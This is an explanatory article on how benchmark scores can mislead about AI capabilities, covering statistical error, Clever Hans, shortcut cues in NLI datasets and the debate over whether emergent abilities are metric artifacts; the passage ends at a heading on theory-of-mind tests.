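# AI capability claims later explained as measurement artifacts

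## How a test score becomes a claim about ability

Researchers and companies find out what an AI model can do mostly by testing it, usually on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They use the scores to compare models and to make capability claims, which are statements that a model can do a kind of task, such as solving mathematical problems or repairing software. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 studies of what goes wrong in benchmarking, notes that the European Union's AI Act also uses benchmarks to help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

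Some well-known capability claims turned out to rest on a measurement artifact, a result produced by the way testers measured an ability and not by the ability itself. Artifacts can also hide an ability that a model has. Both are possible because a score is only evidence about an ability. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) argues that benchmark results look like direct measurements but are inferences, which depend on an idea of what being capable means that testers seldom spell out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out one philosophical account, in which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". On this account, a bad score may mean only that the test never got the model to try.

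### From output to claim

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. They describe a benchmark as a chain that runs from a phenomenon of interest to a task that stands in for it, then to a metric (the rule that turns a model's outputs into a number) and finally to a claim. In one of their examples, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school math word problems, and the metric is exact match with the answer key.

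An invented question of that type is: "A baker sells 14 loaves at $3 each and spends $12 on flour. How much money is left?" A model writes a few lines ending with "$30.00". The metric compares this output with the answer key and gives a 1 or a 0. The average over all the questions is, say, 80%. The testers compare this with a baseline, the result from which they measure improvement, in this case an older model's 74%. They then write that the new model is better at logical reasoning.

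Measurement errors can begin with the model's output, which depends on the prompts, tools, time, tokens and number of attempts the model gets. A low token limit, for example, may cut the model off before it reaches an answer. The computers used for the test can also affect the score. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran the same small models on five computer clusters, and one model's score on a mathematics contest varied by up to 8 points.

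When a single item is scored, a strict exact-match rule may reject "$30.00" because the answer key has "30". The opposite error is to credit a right answer reached by a wrong route. Jo and Wilson borrow terms for both errors from educational testing. A "slip" is a wrong answer from someone who has the skill, and a "guess" is a right answer from someone who lacks it, whether by luck or by a shortcut.

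How well an average score measures an ability depends on which questions are chosen. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from an exam that forbids calculators. The exam's writers chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The comparison fails if the older model scored its 74% without a calculator and the new model used one. The claim may also be broader than the test supports. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they see a problem when readers treat success on "math problems" as evidence of "logical reasoning".

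That last worry concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A common threat to construct validity is a confound, which is something other than the claimed ability that varies with it and could produce the same score. In the baker's case, reading comprehension is a confound, because a model that reads badly will fail the question however well it subtracts. To separate the ability from a confound, a tester needs a control condition, a matched test on which a model using a shortcut would answer differently from one with the ability. For example, changing the story so that the baker gives the loaves away, but keeping the same numbers, would catch a model that merely multiplies and subtracts the numbers it finds.

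### How much of a score is chance

Even with good questions and good grading, a score on a short test is a rough figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics from the AI company Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool that the testers could have used. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

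SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is roughly the typical distance between the observed score and the score the model would get on the whole pool. Here p is the proportion of correct answers, and p(1 − p) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, which is largest at p = 0.5. Averaging n answers divides that variance by n, and taking the square root puts the result in the same units as the score.

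Many studies of reasoning models use a 30-question test that combines one year's two 15-question exams from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. For a model that scores 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or about 9 points, and the usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 32% to 68%. The difference between two such models is even less certain, because both scores vary by chance. Its standard error is about 13 points, so one model would have to lead by about 25 points, or nearly eight questions, for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

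When both models answer the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting their results question by question, which makes the comparison more precise without adding questions. If the correlation between the two sets of answers is 0.5, the required lead falls to about 18 points, which is still five or six questions. Reducing the standard error of a single score to one point takes 2,500 questions.

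If anything, these figures understate the uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that this method usually gives error bars that are too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Related questions also make the error bars too small, because ten questions about one passage of text carry less information than ten about different passages. On one reading test, Miller found that the standard error corrected for this was three times the simple one.

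Some of the chance in a score comes from the model. Most language models pick their words partly at random, and a seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training or evaluation run. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 different seeds each and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure looks too high. If answers to different questions are independent, the standard deviation between runs of a 30-question test can hardly exceed 9 points, so the 15 probably describes some wider measure of spread. They are still right that chance can reorder a ranking when each model is run only once, and they recommend averaging at least ten runs. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation between runs, but not the effect of which 30 questions happen to be on the test.

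Scores on longer tests vary less from run to run, but they still vary. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs each of six set-ups on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The score moved by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used, and many papers announce gains of about that size from a single run.

Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that chance makes accuracy comparisons on AIME 2025, which has 30 questions, "questionable". Yet only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software tool for such tests, reanalysed one public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. Official guidance is only now being drafted. NIST, the US standards institute,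 took comments until March 2026 on a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

Chance is the easier half of the problem, because more questions and more runs reduce it. Jo and Wilson write the score on an item as a sum:

observed score = true score + effect of phrasing + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

Repeating the same test averages out only random error. If a question's phrasing gives away its answer, a thousand runs will produce a precise but inaccurate estimate of ability.

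### False scores, misread scores and old scores

Capability claims have failed for different reasons. In some cases the score was wrong because the answer key had errors or the program that read the answers missed some of them, and a corrected run gives a different score.

In other cases the score is correct but people misinterpret it. When a model's training data includes test questions or their answers, which is called contamination, the model may get 90% of the questions right, but it is a mistake to expect the same on new ones. People also disagree about emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and about false-belief tasks, which use stories to test whether a model can predict what a character who lacks some information will do. These disagreements are mostly about how to interpret scores that everyone accepts.

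A finding can also be true but out of date. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes new benchmarks as appearing and falling "with clockwork regularity". If a 2026 model passes a test that a 2023 model failed, that does not make the 2023 result an artifact, because the result was about the 2023 model. Likewise, proof that an early success was an artifact does not establish what later models can do.

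### Clever Hans

The classic case of a misread score is Hans, a horse owned by the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten. In Berlin in 1904, Hans answered sums, read words and named dates by tapping his hoof. A commission looked for tricks and found none, because there were none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then worked out what the horse was responding to, as he describes in *Clever Hans* (English edition 1911).

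Pfungst's main control was varying whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right this way, and 29 of 31 when the two men repeated them knowing both numbers. Pfungst also fitted Hans with large blinders, and the horse was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and 6% of those in which he could not.

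A sloppier control would have given the opposite result. Von Osten had first supplied smaller blinders, and in 39 of 108 trials with them, nobody could tell whether Hans was peering past the edge. Hans answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it seem that Hans didn't need to see anyone. Von Osten also theorized that Hans heard the questioner's inner speech, and his tests supported this. Hans answered wrongly in 95% of trials with the sound blocked and in none with it unblocked. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans got some answers right with the sound blocked, and did just as well when Pfungst had not asked the question even silently.

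Pfungst had shown that Hans could not calculate, but he still had to explain how the horse got answers right. By watching von Osten, he found that questioners bent forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up a little when the count reached the right number, which stopped it. He then wrote that, if this explanation was correct, the movements had to accompany every success, with every questioner, and be missing or mistimed in the failures. Suppressing them had to spoil the performance, and making them on purpose had to produce any answer he chose.

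Some of the evidence that Hans was reacting to his questioner's movements was weak. Observers with stopwatches timed six series of trials, and in only three did von Osten's head movement come before the horse's reaction more than half the time. Pfungst got much stronger evidence by trying to produce wrong answers. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. Asked for 3 plus 4, Hans tapped 14. Pfungst's book records 26 such trials, although some later accounts say he never tried this.

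His procedure sets a fair standard for AI as well. An artifact explanation is itself a hypothesis. It needs evidence that the model used the shortcut, not just that it could have, and that the shortcut accounts for the score or a stated part of it.

### Labelling a pair of sentences from one of them

A 2018 finding shows how much that standard can change a verdict. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. By 2018 the best models got more than 85% right on SNLI, the task's best-known dataset. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the second sentences alone, which should not be enough to determine the label. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, and about 53% in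 the more varied MultiNLI dataset. Always choosing the most common label gives 34 to 35%.

The cause was the way people had written the sentences. Paid workers saw a first sentence and had to write one that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. They fell into habits. For a contradiction, they often added "no" or "nobody", or wrote that somebody was sleeping. For a sentence that followed, they replaced a specific word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal". *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports the same kind of test on ten datasets and proposes it as a routine baseline. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues to the answer in sentences written by language models.

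To test whether leading models depended on the shortcut, Gururangan and colleagues split the test into easy pairs, which their one-sentence classifier had labelled correctly, and hard pairs, which it had mislabelled. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models "rely heavily" on the giveaways and that the task "remains a hard open problem".

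The drop is real, but the same numbers are evidence against the stronger reading, that the leading model merely followed giveaways in the second sentence. The hard pairs are the ones the one-sentence classifier got wrong, so it scores zero on them, and a model that merely followed the same giveaways would score about zero too. The leading model scored 72.7% on them, so it must have relied substantially on the first sentence. Subtler giveaways could explain some of this score, but probably not much, since a far stronger model that saw only the second sentence later reached just 70% on the full test.

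That later figure comes from Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, who tested the artifact explanation directly. They took pairs that a shortcut could solve and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct label changed, leaving the second sentence as it was. A model that relied only on the second sentence would keep giving the old label. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they had trained on the ordinary, flawed data, mostly switched to the new one. On the edited SNLI pairs, it was right in 76 to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change. It was right in only 42% of cases when the label changed from "neither" to "follows", so their statement that accuracy was consistently above 70% is too generous. They treat a high score from the second sentence alone as a warning that models might be ignoring the first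 sentence, not as proof that they are.

Their result also doesn't show that every model avoids the shortcut. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues ran a similar test on ten datasets. They replaced the first part of each input with an unrelated one and checked whether the model's answer changed. How much models relied on the shortcut depended mainly on the dataset. Adding worked examples to the prompt for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, raised its test accuracy but made it less attentive to the part that had been replaced.

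## Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Emergent abilities are those that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Sceptics argue that the models were improving steadily, and that the way testers scored the answers hid the improvement until it was well advanced.

Both sides agree that large models can do things that smaller ones can't, as Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* points out. The capability claims therefore hold whichever side is right. The dispute is over whether the abilities appeared abruptly and without warning, which matters to anyone who hopes to foresee dangerous abilities by testing smaller models first.

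### The evidence of 2022

Researchers usually measure a language model's size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. By 2022 they knew that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as parameters, data and computing power grow. Scores on particular tasks did not always improve as smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) surveyed tasks on which smaller models did no better than guessing and larger ones did far better. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, and wrote that such an ability therefore could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models.

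Their main evidence is a set of eight curves from five families of models. On a mix of three-digit addition, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3's accuracy stayed close to zero until the model reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA, Google's model, stayed there until 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than chance, while models with 70 to 280 billion scored substantially higher. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes accuracy figures for three-digit addition alone: 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for 13 billion and 80% for 175 billion.

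One of the eight abilities that researchers could not predict was scoring above chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands how a word is used. GPT-3 failed it at every size, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. They proposed building a model that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and the same general design as GPT-3, and it scored above chance.

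Wei and colleagues accepted that the thresholds could change. They list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance but larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. They also raised the metric objection themselves, writing that a test that gives credit only for a perfect long answer may hide many small gains until they look like one sudden gain.

Wei and colleagues' own checks had mixed results. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the probabilities that small LaMDA models gave to the right answers were improving while their scores stayed flat, which supports the objection that all-or-nothing scoring hides gradual progress. But on three tasks that call for written answers, they tried every metric that BIG-Bench offered, including several that give partial credit, and the jump appeared under all of them. They concluded that all-or-nothing scoring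 was at best an incomplete explanation.

Krakauer and colleagues object to the word "emergent" itself. In complexity science, a property is emergent when it allows a new and simpler description of a system, as fluid dynamics describes water without following each molecule. This definition doesn't require a sudden change. By their standard, evidence of emergence would be a change in how the model represents the problem internally, and whether test scores jump or rise smoothly is not evidence either way.

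### How steady progress can look like a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the metric objection into a mathematical model. A language model writes its answers in tokens, which are pieces of text such as a word or a few digits. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. The loss is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows as that probability shrinks. Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, N:

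loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where α is negative

The constant c sets the scale and α sets how fast the loss falls. The probability of getting one token right follows from the definition of loss:

p(N) = e^(−loss(N))

Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long and that the metric gives credit only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probabilities multiply:

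exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

Counting the wrong tokens is a gentler way to score the same output. Schaeffer and colleagues use token edit distance, the number of tokens a corrector would have to change, add or delete. Its expected value is roughly

wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics give very different pictures of the same three models:

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match accuracy | Expected wrong tokens out of 5 |
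|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

Each 20-point gain in the first column removes exactly one wrong token. The first such gain raises exact-match accuracy by 14 points, and the second raises it by 42.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues say, and this affects how much exact match distorts the results. If every answer were either perfect or entirely wrong, a model with p = 0.7 would score 70% on exact match, and the metric would cause no distortion. Real errors lie somewhere between full independence and this complete clustering. In arithmetic, for instance, one missed carry can make two digits wrong.

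Researchers plot model size on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the size by the same factor. On that axis, raising p to the power L moves the whole one-token curve to the right without making it steeper. Since p^L = e^(−L(N/c)^α), the curve moves by a factor of L^(1/|α|) in model size, which is 25 when α = −0.5 and L = 5. The one-token curve has the same flat start, but at sizes 25 times smaller, which may be too small for anyone to have tested. A long answer brings the flat part and the climb into the range of models that researchers have. Under this formula, the metric determines where the rise happens, and the rise looks surprising if it happens between two sizes that somebody has built.

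Small tests make the flat part of the curve look flatter because a model with low accuracy often scores zero. A model with a true accuracy of 0.5% has a 61% chance (0.995^100) of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. If the answers are five digits long, that accuracy corresponds to getting about 35% of the digits right, compared with 10% for random guessing. On a 10,000-question test, the same model would get about 50 questions right, enough to show that it has some ability.

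Gaps between model sizes can also make an ability seem to emerge suddenly. The addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80% come from three models, and the last is 13 times the size of the second. If each answer is treated as three independent digits (some sums have four), those scores correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. For each doubling in model size, per-digit accuracy rises by about 19 points between the first two models and about 13 between the last two, while exact-match accuracy rises by about 6 points and then 19. The scores are therefore compatible with per-digit progress slowing down while the ability seemed to emerge suddenly. However, this calculation assumes that exact-match accuracy is the cube of per-digit accuracy, so it cannot confirm that relationship.

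### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account by asking four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored answers of four or five digits by exact match, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved gradually with size.

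They also generated more test questions. With the larger tests, every model scored above chance even on exact match, including those that had seemed unable to do the task. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L implies, which gives some support to the independence assumption. The comparison of metrics is the strongest part of the paper because the models, questions and outputs stay the same and only the marking changes. Its weakness is that it covers only four models, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap. Four points can look smooth even if there was an abrupt change between two of them.

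For the second test they analysed published results from BIG-Bench. They used a formula that the benchmark's developers had proposed for spotting sudden gains:

emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps between neighbouring model sizes)

The emergence score is positive if the best task score comes from a larger model than the worst. Task scores of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 60 give an emergence score of 60, because the range of 60 is divided by a typical step of 1. Scores of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 have the same range but a typical step of 15, so they give 4. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most five produced signs of emergence.

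Schaeffer and colleagues then examined a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 survey, had compiled by hand. More than 92% of the cases came from either exact string match or multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise. Finally, they rescored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

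In the third test, the researchers created jumps on purpose. They chose image models because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported abrupt gains in them. One set of networks compressed small photographs and rebuilt them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of images rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff, and the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Models that classify handwritten characters improved smoothly when scored on single images, but they too showed a jump when a success required classifying several images in a row correctly.

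The image experiments resemble Pfungst making Hans tap whatever number he chose, but they are weaker evidence because Pfungst produced the effect in the same horse, while these experiments did not use the language models in question. They confirm what the algebra had already shown, that a metric can make smooth progress look like a jump. Evidence that this happened in the published language-model cases has to come from the other two tests.

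### Smooth averages and separate skills

The mirage argument starts from the premise that a model's underlying accuracy on a task improves smoothly with size. This premise is based on scaling laws, but those describe average loss over all kinds of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of models, describes a theory in which a model learns many separate skills, each of them abruptly. In this theory, average loss still falls smoothly because some skills are useful far more often than others, so the model learns them at different times. The survey also reports a sharp change in overall behaviour that came from many components changing gradually. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence that any one skill improves smoothly.

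Loss on the task itself is better evidence, and Wei and colleagues had already plotted it. For the three tasks with written answers, the loss fell steadily across the small models, but the curve bent visibly at the size where the scores rose sharply. For three multiple-choice tasks, the loss was misleading because larger models gave higher probabilities to both the correct and incorrect options. The two probabilities separated only at about the size where accuracy rose. Below that size, larger models were better at something, perhaps predicting the form of an answer, but not at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

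### What the 92% figure leaves out

The figure of more than 92% is strong evidence that the two metrics are to blame only if a much smaller share of BIG-Bench tasks use them. If half of all tasks used them, a task scored in one of these ways would be more than eleven times as likely as any other task to show a jump. At 85%, it would be only about twice as likely, and at 92%, the choice of metric would make no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues do not give that share. Their finding that most of the 39 metrics never show emergence has the same problem, since many of them, such as the various scores for gender stereotypes, appear to be used for only one or two tasks.

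BIG-Bench often scores the same task with several metrics, so if a jump appears under only one of them, the task itself is probably not the reason. This only partly answers the objection, so the rescored outputs deserve more weight than the count.

The figure also does not measure what share of the jumps would vanish under a different metric, because Schaeffer and colleagues rescored only a few tasks. The other 8% of cases came from two other metrics, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, take them to be cases that remain emergent after a change of metric.

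Schaeffer and colleagues add that some jumps may be due to chance, because people could have searched so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They estimate about a million combinations, but their own figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to 88,000, and the true number must be lower because no task uses every metric. Even so, among tens of thousands of curves, some will jump by chance, especially on small tests. One of the tasks that Wei and colleagues analysed has only 32 questions. But chance doesn't explain the rise in GPT-3's arithmetic scores, which is large and recurs on different kinds of problem.

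### Partial credit for a wrong sum

Rescoring matters only if the new metric is a reasonable measure of the ability. Sanmi Koyejo, senior author of the 2023 paper, argues that partial credit is fairer. Quanta Magazine gives the example of adding 100 and 278, where 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. Jason Wei replies that in arithmetic only the right answer matters.

Token edit distance counts wrong digits, whereas 376 seems a good answer because it is numerically close to the correct sum, 378. An answer of 978 gets a better score than 380 because it has one wrong digit instead of two, even though 978 is off by 600 and 380 is off by 2. The metric also gives partial credit to methods that are not addition. A model that adds each column separately and never carries would answer 2,457 + 1,368 with 3,715. The correct sum is 3,825, so the model gets two of the four digits right without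 being able to add.

Exact match is therefore the better measure of whether a model can add, as Wei argues. But it is a poor measure of how close a model is to being able to add, which someone needs to know before saying that the ability appeared suddenly. Wei and colleagues used exact match for both purposes. They were right that the large models could do these sums but wrong to suggest that the smaller ones had made no progress, as their own loss curves had already shown.

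Wei and colleagues left two tasks out of their comparison of metrics because partial credit does not make sense for them. One of these tasks asks the model to unscramble the letters of a word.

### Sharp is not the same as unpredictable

Schaeffer and colleagues define emergence by two properties, sharpness and unpredictability, and treat evidence against one as evidence against the other. But a change can have either property without the other. Water freezes sharply at a predictable temperature, and a share price can move unpredictably in small steps.

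With a smooth curve, a forecaster could in principle measure the loss on a task in small models, extend the curve to larger ones, and convert the result into exact-match accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues instead showed after the fact that the results fit a smooth curve, which is easier than predicting where the next point will fall. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities "are still unpredictable" in the sense that the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when.

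Converting per-token accuracy to whole-answer accuracy also magnifies forecasting errors. A forecaster who expects the next model to get between 87% and 93% of tokens right would predict that a five-token answer will be fully correct between 50% and 70% of the time. For a 50-token answer, per-token accuracy between 97% and 99% gives a range from about 22% to about 60%. Many useful outputs, such as a working computer program, are much longer than 50 tokens.

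Sharp gains can be forecast to some extent, however. Barez and colleagues describe a method that gives small models extra training on the task in question, which makes the ability appear earlier. By varying the amount of extra training and extrapolating back to none, researchers could tell whether the ability would be present in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much computing power. That range is short, since GPT-3's largest version used nearly 14 times the computing power of the next largest.

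### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found some jumps that remained under continuous metrics, which suggests that the choice of metric does not explain every jump. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. They plotted each score against the model's loss on its training text instead of its size. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores.

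On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to rise. The four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. When Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on the two exams with a continuous metric, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, the threshold stayed at the same loss. Small test size does not explain the threshold either, because MMLU has 14,042 questions, which makes the standard error of a score at the guessing level less than half a point.

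The Brier score improved even before the threshold, which seemed to contradict this, but Du and colleagues explain that such an improvement is no sign of ability. For example, suppose two models ignore the question. One always gives option A a probability of 100%, and the other gives each of four options 25%. If the correct answers are spread evenly, their Brier scores are 1.5 and 0.75, where lower is better. The second model's score is twice as good, although it is no better at answering the questions. An improvement down to 0.75 may therefore only mean that a model has stopped giving high probabilities to wrong answers.

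Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the four LaMDA tasks whose jumps had vanished under the Brier score. By their calculation, only the largest model did better than guessing on those tasks, so the jump was still there. This assumes that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score in the published plots by the number of options, which Du and colleagues inferred from one value that would otherwise be too low. The rebuttal is therefore plausible but not proven. Their general point, that a smooth curve under a new metric counts as progress only where it is better than guessing, holds either way.

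However, they found that scores rose gradually past the threshold as the loss fell further, rather than jumping suddenly. Extrapolating from the flat part of the curve would still fail to predict this rise. They tried continuous metrics only on the two exams, not on the mathematics problems.

Another possible confound in multiple-choice exams is that a model must learn to answer with a letter before its score can reflect its knowledge. Zhao and colleagues attribute MMLU's jumps partly to this. It can hardly fully explain Du and colleagues' results, because their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format.

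### Luck between training runs

Most published curves use one trained model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch with 200 seeds at each size, changing only the seed. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models either handled the longer numbers well or failed, with few in between.

As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model per size could instead see the ability appear suddenly, at a size that depended largely on luck. Suppose the chance of success is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. With one run of each, there is a 32% chance that only the large model succeeds, which looks like a jump between medium and large, and a 32% chance that only the small model fails, which looks like a jump between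 small and medium.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups by using a continuous metric, the model's highest loss on any token in each answer. The groups remained. This metric is still severe, since a single bad token determines the result, but they found the same pattern with ordinary loss in larger models. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, reset its last layers to random values and trained it again on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, the 80 versions split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring 25% or above. Their losses also formed two groups, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group (p < 0.001).

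Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so these groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the required format. The experiment is therefore better evidence about learning a format than about acquiring knowledge. It also supports the concern that a knowledgeable model can score zero on a multiple-choice exam until it learns how to reply.

Zhao and colleagues found an abrupt change with model size. Below a certain size, none of their models learned to add, but a distinct group of successful models appeared suddenly at two attention heads per layer, or at three layers. (An attention head is a component that lets a model draw on earlier parts of the text.) The researchers interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a curve drawn from single runs would put the threshold too high. These were tiny models trained on an artificial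 task, and nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a model the size of GPT-3 to see whether the same is true there.

### Jumps during training

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when a single model acquires an ability. It uses Pythia, a set of open models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. In one task, the model sees a sequence that ends in 9, then the same sequence up to 8, and has to predict the 9. The probability it gives to the correct token stays very low for much of training, then rises sharply between consecutive saved copies, which are at most 1,000 training steps apart.

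Only one token is involved here, so p^L cannot be the cause. A sceptic could still object that probability is itself a nonlinear function of loss, so a rise in probability from 0.01% to 1% is a large fall in loss but is invisible on a plot of probabilities. Two further experiments weaken this objection.

In the first, Baherwani and colleagues compared saved copies of the model from just before and just after the jump. Some attention heads had switched from spreading their attention evenly to following a useful pattern, such as looking back to where the same text had appeared before. Putting the later attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the earlier copy gave it most of the ability. The heads that made the difference were the ones suited to copying, although a model that only counts upwards would also answer 9.

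In the second, they trained a small model on an artificial task in which each output depends on three particular inputs. The loss itself stayed level for long periods, then dropped each time the model found the right inputs for one more output. When the researchers biased the model's attention towards the right inputs from the start, it learned smoothly and almost at once. So in this task, at least, the model was slow to learn because it had to find the right inputs.

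Larger models learned these abilities earlier on average, and more reliably. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned the sequence task, while some runs of smaller models never did. How much the timing varies between runs is less settled. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that abilities generally appeared at similar stages of training across seeds, though a few runs differed substantially.

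These findings contradict the 2023 paper less directly than they may seem to. Wei and colleagues claimed that an ability is absent in models up to some size and present in larger ones. Baherwani and colleagues describe jumps over time within one model, and most of what Zhao and colleagues report is variation between models of the same size. A model can learn something suddenly while the average over many models rises gradually with size, just as each student in a class may grasp a proof in an instant while the share who understand it rises gradually over the hour. Barez and colleagues conclude that metrics explain some reported cases of emergence but not all. That seems right, but much of the evidence they cite for cases that metrics don't explain comes from single training runs, so it concerns a broader question than whether abilities appear suddenly as models get larger.

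### Which cases the metric explains

The explanation works best for the GPT-3 family's arithmetic, where answers were several digits long and had to be entirely correct. Rescoring the same outputs with a different metric showed gradual improvement instead of a sudden jump, and larger tests found some ability in models that had seemed to have none. Other tasks with long answers and all-or-nothing scoring are good candidates for the same explanation, but each needs to be rescored to confirm it, because Wei and colleagues found three tasks where performance jumped under every available metric.

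Several of the best-known curves from 2022 have never been rescored with a different metric. Schaeffer and colleagues could not rescore PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla because the models were private, so they could not check cases such as PaLM's success at Word in Context. They write that nothing in their paper should be taken to mean that language models cannot have emergent abilities. On MMLU, Du and colleagues found a threshold under a continuous metric, which is evidence against a purely metric explanation, at least for their models.

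Wei and colleagues also reported a kind of emergence that the formula cannot explain, in which a training method helps large models but not small ones. In one study, training on tasks phrased as instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and improved performance only at around 100 billion. Raising p to the power L exaggerates the difference between two versions of a model, but the version with the higher p always has the higher p^L, so the change from harm to benefit must have another cause. Model size alone did not determine the change, because another group soon got a similar benefit in a model of 11 billion parameters with a different design.

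## Theory-of-mind tests and altered stories

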